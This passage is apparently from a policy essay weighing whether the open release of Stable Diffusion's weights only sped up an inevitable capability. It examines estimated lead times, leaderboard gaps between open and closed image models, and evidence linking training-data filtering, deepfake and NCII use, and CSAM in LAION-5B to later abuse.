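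Better evidence came out years later in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Willison (2026) reproduces an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, three days after the waiting list ended. Altman proposed soon releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". So Stability AI did influence what OpenAI's leaders considered. But the email is about language models and gives no reason for the decision on DALL·E 2. OpenAI also did not carry out the plan at the time, and its next open-weight language model came out only in August 2025.

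Altman reasoned that an open release would discourage others from publishing models of similar power and make it harder for new projects to find funding. If he was right, an open release can slow some developers, because few investors will pay for a copy of something that is already free. A release would then make one model available sooner but delay others, which makes the lead time harder to estimate.

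The release of Stable Diffusion's weights may also have contributed to the launch of ChatGPT. Willison quotes a February 2023 Forbes article reporting that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to concentrate on more specialised products. It returned to the idea in November, after those products had failed to catch on inside the company and while tools like Stable Diffusion were setting off a boom in AI. But Forbes didn't say which of these two causes mattered more, and image generators might have set off a boom even if none of their weights had been public.

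The evidence about investment is no clearer. Coatue, an investment firm that later backed Stability AI, first wrote to Mostaque about ten days after the test version opened in early August, according to Fortune (2024). That was probably before the public could download the weights. More than a thousand people had joined the model's chat forum in the first three days, so the test version's popularity may have been enough to attract investors, although Stability AI had already promised to publish the weights. In *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*, Smith (2023) credited the wider surge in venture capital to ChatGPT and DALL·E, both of which were closed.

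More open models followed quickly. Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion in October, and Stability AI published version 2.0 in November. However, Stability AI had described the original as the first of a series before the public could download it, so the public's response to the release cannot have prompted the series.

The release affected a closed developer most directly when Midjourney used the weights. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that within three days of the release, Midjourney had let its users combine its model with Stable Diffusion, then switched the feature off until it could control potentially harmful pictures. The published model sped up Midjourney's work but also created a safety problem that the company had to solve itself.

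### Who benefited, and from what

The benefits of image generators are easier to demonstrate than the benefits of publishing their weights. When Andrew Ng praised Stable Diffusion in *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI*, he mentioned that a generated picture had just won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair, but The Washington Post reported that the picture was made with Midjourney, not Stable Diffusion. Ng was also excited that developers were building Stable Diffusion into their own drawing tools, which is a better example of the benefits of open weights.

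Open weights also let people avoid an operator's clumsier restrictions. Mostaque complained to The Verge that DALL·E 2 refused prompts with words like "Ukraine" and "Odesa", presumably to prevent misinformation about the war. That would also have blocked harmless pictures of the city. The Chinese company Baidu prohibited pictures of Tiananmen Square in its generator. An operator can't impose these rules, or rules that protect people, on a model that runs on someone's own computer.

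Public weights helped people who could not pay for image generation, but the benefit is easy to exaggerate. DALL·E 2 gave each user 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month, and sold more at $15 for 115. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could make unlimited pictures with Stable Diffusion for the price of the electricity, but a person who cannot spare $15 is unlikely to own an expensive gaming card. The free notebooks and versions for weaker machines, which volunteers could make only because they had the weights, probably helped such people more than the original file did.

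Stability AI emphasized competition when it addressed legislators, arguing in a submission to the House of Representatives that developers can freely adapt an open model and build new applications on it (Stability AI, 2023). Brooks, who handled public policy for the company, warned the Senate of an economy that depends on "black box" technology from a few large firms, which small businesses can neither examine nor replace. The company had an interest in this argument, and the early evidence for it is mixed. Small firms built products on Stable Diffusion within days. But OpenAI left its prices unchanged when it dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator*, 2022), even though a free alternative had been available for five weeks.

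It was also uncertain whether this kind of competition could last. Latent Space pointed out that free models reduce the value of owning a proprietary one, and asked how Stability AI would earn back its training costs. Mostaque answered that it would sell large-scale service, as other open-source companies do. If a developer cannot recover its costs this way, it may not be able to afford the next open model.

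Artists had reason to doubt that they would share in the gains. The Algorithmic Bridge enthusiastically welcomed the release but still expected many creative workers to lose their jobs. Willison, who was just as impressed, called the model a direct threat to the livelihoods of people whose work had helped train it without their consent. Ng predicted that artists who use AI will largely replace those who don't, which would benefit only the first group. Image generation in general causes these losses, but a free model that anyone can adapt probably brings them sooner.

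For researchers, the weights matter most when a service would hide what they want to study. Some research on bias is possible without weights. Outside researchers whom OpenAI invited to test DALL·E 2 found that prompts for a chief executive produced only white men. But OpenAI confirmed to The Verge that it later began adding phrases such as "Asian woman" to some prompts without showing the user. Anyone who then tested the service for bias was measuring the model and the hidden additions together. With the weights, a researcher can test the model alone and repeat the test on the same model years later.

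How much open weights help researchers depends on what they study. People who build detectors of generated pictures need many examples, which they can make cheaply with an open model or buy from a closed one. People who study watermarks, hidden signals that mark a picture as generated, need the weights more if they want to know whether a mark survives changes to the model itself. Having both the weights and the training pictures helps researchers find out whether a model has memorised those pictures. The training pictures can be useful even without the weights. Willison and Andy Baio examined 12 million of the 2.3 billion pictures used to train Stable Diffusion, which was possible because the dataset was public.

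Researchers could have done much of this work with the gated access Stability AI gave them before the public release. But gated access alone would have excluded the volunteers who got the model running on laptops, because they had no research project to put on an application.

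## Whether a comparable open model would have appeared anyway

The volunteers who got Stable Diffusion running on laptops relied on its released weights. Premise 1 of the acceleration-only argument is that, without that release, someone else would soon have published similar weights. This can't be tested directly, but the record shows who else was close to publishing such a model and what they still lacked.

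### Open image generation before August 2022

People could turn text into pictures with free software more than a year before Stable Diffusion was released. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that had been public since April 2021 and combines two pretrained models without further training. VQGAN generates a picture, CLIP measures how well it matches the prompt, and the software adjusts the picture to improve the match. In the paper's experiments, the software repeated this process 400 times.

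Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched 12 prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6. The better of two small versions of GLIDE that OpenAI had published averaged 3.3, and minDALL-E, an open imitation of OpenAI's first DALL-E, averaged 2.7. However, Crowson and colleagues had chosen the prompts themselves, and they were not mainly trying to make pictures that pass for photographs. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, judge that VQGAN-CLIP took a lot of expertise and left visible flaws that marked its pictures as synthetic. This judgment doesn't come only from rivals, since Stella Biderman co-wrote both papers.

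Boris Dayma, a machine-learning consultant, built another imitation, DALL-E mini, in the summer of 2021. According to its description on Hugging Face, it was 27 times smaller than the original DALL-E, took three days to train on a single small Google machine, and made worse pictures. It became an internet craze in June 2022, when users were making around 50,000 pictures a day, according to *Text-to-Image Goes Viral*.

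The closest model to Stable Diffusion was its predecessor. In their latent diffusion paper of December 2021, Rombach and colleagues tested a text-to-image model with 1.45 billion weights. They measured it with FID, a common score that compares the statistics of many generated pictures with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better. Their model scored 12.63, and the full GLIDE, which had about four times as many weights, scored 12.24. By April 2022, Rombach and colleagues had put this model's weights online too, along with a page where anyone could try it.

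But closed models were improving quickly. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reported an FID of 7.27 for Google's Imagen and 10.39 for DALL-E 2. On 200 difficult prompts, human raters strongly preferred Imagen's pictures to those from both latent diffusion and VQGAN-CLIP. The open weights of spring 2022 could therefore compete with the closed models of 2021, but not with those of 2022.

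Google withheld Imagen partly because of its training data. About 400 million of the captioned pictures came from LAION-400M, a public collection in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Saharia and colleagues cited this finding as one reason Imagen was not suitable for public use. Rombach and colleagues had trained their model on the same collection and published the weights. The method and nearly half of the data behind Imagen were thus already public.

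### Was Stable Diffusion a copy?

In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew treat Stable Diffusion as a copy that the publication of DALL-E 2 made possible. They add that Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a principal inspiration. In its launch announcement, however, Stability AI wrote that the model built on its lead researchers' work on latent diffusion, combined with insights from Crowson's models, DALL-E 2, Imagen and many others.

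The technical record suggests that Stable Diffusion's developers did not take its design from DALL-E 2. The latent diffusion paper came out four months before DALL-E 2, and Esser, Rombach and a colleague had also built VQGAN, an earlier model on which it drew. In DALL-E 2, one diffusion model turns the prompt into a CLIP description of a picture, and others draw the picture and enlarge it in stages. Stable Diffusion has no such chain of models. It does use CLIP, but CLIP was openly released before DALL-E 2.

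"Copycat" poorly describes the design of Stability AI's model, though it may be fair to the product, since DALL-E 2 had shown the public what a good image generator could do and Stability AI offered something similar with fewer restrictions.

The two accounts attribute the acceleration to different groups. If Casper and colleagues are right, OpenAI started the process by demonstrating its model, even though it kept the weights closed. A government that wanted to slow the spread would then have to deal with the few companies that are first to build such systems. If the developers are right, the university researchers supplied the method, Stability AI supplied the computing, and little would have changed if OpenAI had not demonstrated its model in April.

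The developers' account makes it harder to defend the release as inevitable, because the more original their work was, the less obvious it is that others were about to do the same. The best counterargument is that the researchers had already published their method, so by 2022 others could have scaled it up without them.

Published papers clearly did spread capability, even without weights. A good example is classifier-free guidance, a technique that Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, who later worked on Imagen, described in 2021. At each step, the model estimates the noise in a picture once with the caption and once without it, and the software exaggerates the difference. Saharia and colleagues give the rule as

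ε̃ = w ε(z, c) + (1 − w) ε(z)

Here z is the noisy picture, c is the encoded caption and w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 1 the caption has its ordinary effect, and a larger w makes the picture follow it more closely. Rombach and colleagues needed only the formula to add guidance to their latent diffusion model, which improved its FID from 23.31 to 12.63.

The effect of a demonstration is harder to measure. DALL-E mini gives some support to Casper and colleagues' view that a demonstration invites copies, because Dayma built it within months of seeing what the closed DALL-E could do. But his model was much weaker than the original, and Rombach and colleagues already had good results before DALL-E 2 appeared. People who cannot train a model gain little from a paper or a demonstration until somebody publishes weights.

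### How long the wait might have been

The lead time depends on how many groups had the means to build a comparable model and wanted to publish it. The computing was not very expensive. Training reportedly cost $600,000, or about $4 for each of the 150,000 processor-hours. At that price, the 2 million hours that Mostaque said the team spent on experiments would have cost another $8 million, but a group that read the published work could have skipped many of those experiments.

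Fewer groups wanted to publish a model than had the means to make one. OpenAI, Google and Midjourney had the means but kept their weights private. According to Latent Space, Meta gave researchers the weights of a large language model in May 2022, so it might have done the same with an image model. Dayma wanted to publish but apparently lacked the money. Many of the people who had made open image generation work were already part of the Stable Diffusion project. Stability AI employed Crowson as its lead developer of generative AI, and in its announcement it thanked EleutherAI and LAION, two groups that made open models and datasets. Only this collaboration clearly had both the means and the wish to publish, though others may have been working without announcing it.

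The answer depends on who would have held back. Suppose first that Stability AI had withdrawn, but the researchers at LMU Munich and Runway had still wanted to publish. They had the method, the code and a public dataset, and the training took less than a month. They would have needed a new sponsor, and finding one might have taken a few months. Runway released version 1.5 itself that October, so it was evidently willing to publish. On these assumptions, a comparable open model would have appeared about three to six months later than the actual release.

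If the whole collaboration had kept its weights private, someone else would have had to assemble a team, find the money and repeat at least some of the experiments. The first DALL-E is a rough precedent. OpenAI announced it in January 2021, and it had an FID of 17.89. The latent diffusion model that clearly beat this score had public weights by April 2022, 15 months later. A newcomer in August 2022 could have started from better published methods, but would have lacked the people who had developed them. A delay of six to 18 months seems reasonable.

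The overall estimate is therefore a delay of three to 18 months, a judgement based on two scenarios and one precedent. The true figure was probably in the lower half of that range, because the cost was modest and DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had already shown demand. In the invented example with 1,000 cases of abuse a month, the range would mean 3,000 to 18,000 additional cases. It is fair to call such a delay "soon" in a history of the technology, but the word gives little idea of the harm.

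Falling training costs limit how long a comparable open model could have been delayed. Better methods had already reduced these costs. When Rombach and colleagues tested filling in missing parts of pictures, latent diffusion was at least 2.7 times as fast as diffusion directly on pixels and gave better results. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as Stable Diffusion halved every year after 2022. A group with $300,000 would then have had to wait one year, and a group with $150,000 two years. The halving rate is only an assumption, but any steady fall would eventually have made such a model affordable for a university department, even if every large company had refused to publish.

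The release also changed the incentives of potential rivals. If Altman was right that a free model deters rivals, some competitors were absent because Stable Diffusion existed, and the lead time was shorter than the record suggests. On the other hand, Stable Diffusion's popularity probably persuaded others to build open models. The dates of later open models therefore don't reliably show when those models would have appeared without it.

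### The gap between open and closed models since 2022

The number of open models grew, but closed models kept improving too. A public ranking makes it possible to compare them. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, visitors see two pictures made from the same prompt, without knowing which models made them, and choose the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, a system first used for chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points higher than another should win this share of their comparisons:

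P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The table uses ratings from late September 2026 for the best closed and best open-weight models released by each date.

| By the end of | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap | Closed model's expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | DALL-E 2 (542) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (548) | −6 | 49% |
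| December 2023 | Midjourney v6 (874) | Stable Diffusion XL (677) | 197 | 76% |
| August 2024 | FLUX.1 [pro] (890) | FLUX.1 [dev] (841) | 49 | 57% |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (915) | FLUX.1 [dev] (841) | 74 | 60% |
| April 2025 | GPT Image 1 (1010) | Infinity 8B (874) | 136 | 69% |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 (1105) | FLUX.2 [dev] (1000) | 105 | 65% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 (1195) | Qwen-Image-2.1 (1035) | 160 | 72% |

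The first row makes open models look better than they were, because the ranking includes no version of Midjourney from 2022. The gap between open and closed models was 197 points at the end of 2023 and had shrunk to 49 by August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1. The company published the weights of the [dev] version but not those of the strongest version, [pro]. Since then the gap has grown and shrunk, with no sign that open models are about to catch up for good. Both open and closed models have improved greatly, however. Qwen-Image-2.1, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is rated almost 500 points above DALL-E 2, which OpenAI considered too risky to open to everyone in April 2022.

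The gap can also be measured by how many months open models took to catch up with closed ones. Playground v2.5 matched DALL-E 3 after five months, and HunyuanImage 3.0, from the Chinese company Tencent, passed Google's Imagen 3 after nine. Midjourney v6 kept its lead for 14 months. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 also led for 14 months, until Ideogram 4.0 came out in June 2026, although FLUX.2 [dev] had come within ten points of it after seven months. No open model had matched Google's Nano Banana Pro ten months after its release in November 2025. Some of these models' ratings differ by less than the margin of error, so open models may have caught up a little earlier or later than these figures suggest.

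Another ranking shows a similar gap. On 19 January 2026, when Arena (2026) had over 4 million votes, its best open-weight model was one of Tencent's, in eighth place. It was 88 points behind OpenAI's leading model, compared with the 105-point gap in the table for the end of December.

The early results also agree fairly well. Artificial Analysis launched its ranking in 2024 with about 45,000 votes. Playground v2.5 was already ahead of DALL-E 3, and voters chose DALL-E 2 less than a quarter of the time. *Image Generators in the Arena* reported that DALL-E 3 HD, the more expensive version, was barely ahead of Playground.

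Ratings shift as votes come in and the site updates its scale. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis rated OpenAI's GPT Image 2 as 109 points ahead of Nvidia's Cosmos3, then the best open model. By September, the gap was 178 points. The table takes every rating from one date to avoid mixing scales, but a change of 50 points between two rows is still only weak evidence of a real difference.

Another limitation is that voters judge which picture looks better, while a person who wants to make a fake of a classmate may care more about whether the model runs on an ordinary computer and how easily it can learn a face. A model 160 points behind the leader may be good enough for that purpose.

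### Many publishers and the effect of one release

In August 2022, one collaboration published a model that nobody else had matched with open weights. By September 2026, 18 organisations had open-weight models in Artificial Analysis's ranking, although Fal was listed only for faster versions of other companies' models. Six organisations had built models rated within 50 points of the best open one: Alibaba, Ideogram, Black Forest Labs, InclusionAI, Tencent and Nvidia.

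This makes the lead time of a typical release much shorter. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which is rated two points lower than FLUX.1 [dev], two months after that model came out in August 2024. Alibaba's Qwen Image Max 2512 came out one month after FLUX.2 [dev] and is also rated two points lower. If Black Forest Labs had kept either model private, people would have waited only a month or two for an open model of about the same quality, unless the other company published its model only in response to the Black Forest Labs release.

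The effect on quality is small as well. If Alibaba had not published Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open model in September 2026 would have been Ideogram 4.0, which is rated 24 points lower. That gap implies that viewers would prefer Qwen-Image-2.1's picture in about 53% of comparisons. Premise 1 is therefore much easier to defend for an ordinary release today than it was for Stable Diffusion.

But having many publishers does not guarantee a steady supply of open models. Several of the most productive are Chinese companies, which could all stop releasing weights for the same commercial or political reasons. Some already show signs of greater caution. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0, released in July 2026, and Tencent's preview of HunyuanImage 3.5, released in September, are not marked as open in the ranking, although both companies had openly released earlier models in the same series. Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro,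 the stronger version, is rated 53 points above Alibaba's best open model, so part of the gap between open and closed models exists because companies that could narrow it choose not to release their strongest models openly.

The number of publishers also matters less when a release is far ahead of other open models. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT Image 2.5, the top score among open models would immediately rise by 160 points. Judging by how long open models took to match earlier closed ones, people might otherwise wait from five months to well over a year for that quality. OpenAI could not defend such a release by pointing to the 18 organisations that already publish weights, because none of them has published anything comparable.

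## Whether it matters which model is released, or only when

Premise 2 of the acceleration-only argument is that a release changes only the date when the capability becomes widely available. Two models of similar quality can differ in how easily people can use them for abuse, so the number of organisations that now publish weights is not enough to show whether the premise is true. If people also tend to stay with a model they know, a later, more careful release does not undo all the effects of a careless one.

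The Stable Diffusion releases come close to a test of whether it matters which model is released. Stability AI and its partners published three generations in less than a year, and they did not treat sexual pictures in the training data the same way in all three.

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion 1.x came out between August and October 2022 and was trained on LAION-5B pictures with little filtering. For version 2.0, in November, the developers removed adult pictures from the training data with a filter made by LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the dataset, as Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* explains. Mostaque gave child safety as the reason, telling users that an open model could not contain both children and sexual content, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. SDXL followed in July 2023.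 Its technical report does not mention how the developers treated sexual pictures, but Kamachee and colleagues think that Stability AI had resumed training on them after users protested.

They counted the models people had made from each generation on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models that specialise in sexual images. The table gives the number of models with a sexual tag and their ratio to other models. A ratio of 0.49 means 49 sexual models for every 100 others. The last two columns are calculated from these two figures.

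| Generation | Sexual pictures in the training data | Models tagged as sexual | Ratio to other models | Other models | Sexual share of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Lightly filtered | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 | 33% |
| 2.x | Mostly removed | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 | 17% |
| SDXL | Not reported | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 | 41% |

The difference was even larger for pictures. Three searches for sexual images returned a total of 128 results for 2.x, at least 179,345 for 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL. The last two totals are minimums because Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search. Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering and reduced sexual use, but say that changes in model design or user preferences may also have contributed.

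The number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200 between version 1 and version 2, but the number of other models also fell, by a factor of about 80. Most of the drop therefore happened because people made few models of any kind with version 2. The ratio of sexual models to other models fell only from 0.49 to 0.20. If version 2 had attracted as many other models as version 1 and kept its own ratio, Civitai would have had about 15,000 sexual models for it, 59% fewer than for version 1. The actual number was 99.5% fewer.

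The better percentage for describing the filter's effect depends on why people avoided version 2. If they avoided it because it could not make sexual images, then the filter caused its unpopularity, and the higher percentage is closer to the truth. Some people did avoid it for that reason. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content" ("not safe for work", usually meaning sexual). But another user also complained about its pictures of celebrities and its imitations of artists, and those weaknesses had a different cause.

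The tags are also only a rough guide to abuse. They cover drawn characters and invented people as well as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which shows a real, identifiable adult who did not agree to it. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, so the count probably misses many of the models that matter most for NCII. A base model that already makes sexual images well may also need fewer add-ons, so counting add-ons could understate its use.

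### Why people avoided version 2

For version 2.0, Stability AI replaced OpenAI's text encoder, CLIP, with OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed. Mostaque explained that OpenAI's training data had contained many celebrities and artists and LAION's had not. Fortune (2022) likewise attributed the loss of artists' styles to the way the model processed prompts, and only the loss of sexual content to the filter. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*, called version 2.0 "a very different model" on which many old prompting tricks no longer worked. The new encoder may have hindered people who wanted to make fakes of celebrities as much as the filter did.

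The filter also removed many harmless pictures. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had dramatically reduced the number of people in the dataset, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Some of those who rejected version 2.0 may have wanted just ordinary portraits.

Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks. The filter scores each picture for how likely it is to be unsafe, and a model card hosted by Microsoft describes a threshold of 0.1 as conservative. The developers trained one variant of version 2.1 for another 220,000 steps with a threshold of 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. Stability AI said the new setting still removed adult content, but a threshold of 0.98 removes only pictures scored as almost certainly unsafe. Version 2.x is therefore not a clean example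 of a filtered model. If the strict filter had been the only problem, the looser one should have brought some users back, yet the whole 2.x line has only 186 sexual models on Civitai. Either users' first impression lasted or the other changes mattered too.

People who disliked version 2 could also keep using version 1. This cannot be the whole explanation, because many of them later moved to SDXL even though version 1 was still available. But SDXL gave them a better reason to move than version 2 had. It is 129 points above Stable Diffusion 2.1 in the Artificial Analysis ranking, so voters should prefer its picture about two times out of three. It is also uncertain whether SDXL is a third test of filtering. Kamachee and colleagues infer that its training data included sexual pictures partly because people use it so much for sexual images, so that use is not independent evidence that the training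 data caused it.

The comparison cannot show what would have happened if the filtered model had come first. Mostaque told critics that they could add sexual content to version 2.0 by fine-tuning it, and one online group planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Few people had reason to do either while version 1 was available. Without it, some people probably would have, and everyone else could have used a single good result shared as a file. The lower percentage, 59%, is therefore a better guess than 99.5% for the effect of filtering the first release, and even that may be too high.

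### Ten open video models

Kamachee and colleagues also studied video generators, where they expected the same pattern as with images. In October 2025, they searched Hugging Face for general-purpose open video models with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month and found ten families. To count how often people used each family, they explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most offered no usable counts. They used six Reddit forums, three of them for sexual content, along with Civitai and a site that archives models from Civitai.

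For each place, they calculated a model's share of the sexual material and its share of everything else. A model whose first share is larger is used disproportionately for sexual content. The table gives both shares for the four models they single out, with the sexual share first.

| Model family | Reddit search results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40.1% / 15.8% | 62.0% / 41.2% | 94.1% / 90.6% |
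| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 45.5% / 24.0% | 7.8% / 8.8% | no count |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 6.0% / 8.7% | 15.9% / 23.7% | 4.9% / 3.3% |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 0.5% / 10.9% | 5.9% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 6.1% |

Sexual use is concentrated on a few models. On Reddit, Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of the search results in the sexual forums and 40% in the others. But only Wan has a larger share of sexual content than of other content on all three measures. On Civitai, it also accounts for nine out of ten non-sexual videos, so its dominance there mostly reflects its general popularity. The measures give conflicting results for LTX-Video. Some of this may be noise, since a search for a short model name can also find unrelated posts.

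*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), an independent study of actual abuse, confirms the concentration. It covers 41 days of posts from an anonymous forum where people ask others to make sexual fakes. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 such images and videos and used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made them. Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos, compared with 7.3% for HunyuanVideo. Among wholly generated images, the Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4% and Black Forest Labs' Flux for 15.3%. The detector can be wrong about individual items, and the study left out partly edited photographs because the detector could not reliably identify their source. Even so, the study addresses the main weakness of the earlier one, which had to use sexual content in general as a stand-in for NCII.

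It is less clear why these models lead. Alibaba reported that it had filtered inappropriate content out of Wan's training data, but gave no details and did not answer when Kamachee and colleagues asked for them. (The section "What a developer can do before releasing weights" covers the limits of such filters.) The developers of another model, CogVideoX, said by email that they had filtered their data, and its share of sexual use was below its share of other use on all three measures. But the same was true of Mochi 1 on both measures that covered it, although its developers had reported no filtering. Reported filtering therefore does not predict sexual use among these ten models, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that developers disclosed too little for a direct test.

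Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) think cheap fine-tuning is the main reason for the rapid rise of deepfake models. They report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that 80% of the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai are LoRA adapters. They think Flux was attractive because it produced better pictures and its design made customisation cheaper. If they are right, people who want to make fakes choose a base model largely for qualities that also attract other users. A developer can hardly remove those qualities without making the model worse for ordinary users.

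Concentration is also weak evidence of what would happen if the leading model were missing. Without Wan, most people who make sexual videos with it might have stopped, or they might have switched to HunyuanVideo within a week, and the figures are compatible with either outcome.

The study includes one closed model for comparison, xAI's Grok Imagine, whose operator deliberately allowed sexual videos. It accounted for 12.7% of the discussion in the sexual Reddit forums, only 0.58 times its share elsewhere. This seemed to show that closed models are used less for sexual content even when their rules are lax. Weeks after the researchers collected their data, however, people began using Grok's image editor to make sexualised pictures of real people on a huge scale. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them of children. Kamachee and colleagues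 give a peak of 7,751 images an hour. These figures are inconsistent, since 3 million in 11 days averages over 11,000 an hour, more than the reported peak, but either one shows that keeping weights private is no substitute for safeguards.

Two of the study's authors, Casper and Yew, also wrote the 2022 critique of OpenAI and Stability AI with Christoffersen, and a third, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gave feedback on it. Casper and Yew had therefore argued publicly that developers share responsibility for abuse before they collected any of these figures. That is a reason to examine the study's inferences closely, though anyone can check the counts, which come from public search pages. Their position has also shifted. In 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew advised against risky work, except to build a less dangerous version of an inevitable capability. The newer paper calls powerful open-weight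 models "likely inevitable", and its main recommendation is to make them less dangerous.

### How early choices persist

The forum study contains some of the best evidence that people stay with old models. When Cui and colleagues collected their data, SDXL was two and a half years old and 323 points behind FLUX.2 [dev], the best open model in the Artificial Analysis ranking. With that gap, voters should prefer the FLUX.2 [dev] picture almost nine times out of ten. Yet SDXL was the base of 35.9% of the 4,216 fine-tuned models that people on the forum had shared, more than any other model.

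The reason is probably the stock of add-ons. SDXL produced 36.4% of the wholly generated images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people, which Cui and colleagues attribute to the many SDXL adapters for particular celebrities. Someone who switches to another base model has to do without these adapters or wait for others to rebuild them. Deleting the adapters also has limited effect. Of the shared sexual models that the researchers traced to one archive, 63% had disappeared from their original hosting site at least once but were still available. Many people had already left version 1 for SDXL, however, so the add-ons don't tie people to a model permanently.

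Training data can have an even longer influence. In March 2022, LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5.85 billion links to pictures. LAION advised against using it for finished industrial products because research on the safety of models trained on such data was still in progress. Stable Diffusion came out five months later, trained on a dataset whose development Stability AI had funded.

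*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023), by Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that the LAION-5B index contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (404 Media, 2024) gives the total as more than 3,000 suspected instances, about a third of them confirmed. *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (SiliconANGLE, 2023) notes that the researchers had checked only part of the dataset, so the true number was probably higher.

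LAION took the dataset offline at once. On 30 August 2024, it published a cleaned version that it had prepared with the Stanford group and two child-protection organisations, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (LAION, 2024). They removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*.

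By then, the weights of Stable Diffusion had been public for two years, and cleaning the index did not change them. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that earlier versions of the model had learned from data that included at least some illegal material. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that when the cleaned set came out, Thiel called for the withdrawal of "tainted models". An older version of Stable Diffusion, which the Stanford group had identified as the most popular model for explicit images, was easy to find until Runway removed it from Hugging Face that same week.

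Only about one in two million of the pictures were illegal (3,000 of 5.85 billion). The Stanford group still thought that they probably affected what the models could produce, and that using them repeated the abuse of the victims, some of whom appeared many times (Fortune, 2023). Mostaque's explanation for version 2.0 suggests that the far more numerous legal adult pictures may have mattered more, because he was worried about a model that had learned about children and about sex separately. If so, a model trained on a dataset with no illegal pictures could still have had much the same problem.

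Thiel blamed competition, which he said had led to many projects being "effectively rushed to market". If he is right, the date of a release affects what kind of model is released, because a developer who hurries is more likely to publish something careless. That would be a further problem for premise 2, which treats an earlier release as the same release on another day. But haste does not fully explain Stable Diffusion. OpenAI had filtered the data for DALL-E 2 before April 2022, and Stability AI used LAION's existing filter for version 2.0 only three months after its first release. Stability AI could have filtered the first version too, though this would probably have meant a short delay and worse pictures of people.

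The same episode also supports openness, at least for data. LAION had argued in 2022 that an open dataset lets outsiders discover dangers that might go unreported in a closed one, and Thiel did that.

### Whether care is pointless once careless models exist

A developer might accept all this and still see no reason to be careful now, arguing that since anyone can download Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Wan, safeguards on the next model only inconvenience honest users. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

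Kamachee and colleagues reply that barriers reduce harm even when determined people can get round them. Their main comparison is with digital piracy. They cite M. Smith, who concluded in a 2023 Hudson Institute publication that legal sales rise by 11 to 14% when search engines remove links to pirated copies. They also cite earlier work by Danaher and colleagues, who found that people turn to legal sources when search engines rank piracy sites lower. Most people who pirate films could still find a copy with some effort, but some do not bother. Kamachee and colleagues expect the same of people who make intimate fakes, because many are teenagers with little technical skill.

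The comparison with piracy supports action by hosting sites better than it supports care by developers. Search engines made existing pirated copies harder to find, but a developer who filters a new model leaves the old ones as easy to download as before. The piracy figures also measure a switch to legal substitutes, and there is none for someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate. Film pirates also have to search for each new film, while someone who has the weights can keep using them without searching again.

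The invented example shows where the cat-out-of-the-bag argument is right. In one variant, developer A's model leads to 1,000 cases of abuse a month, and B's safer model would lead to 800. If A publishes first, B's release doesn't bring the number down to 800, because people can keep using A's model. If B publishes first, the number stays at 800 only until A publishes, unless people have by then built so much around B's model that they don't want to switch. A careless release can therefore have a lasting effect, which a careful release before it may only delay.

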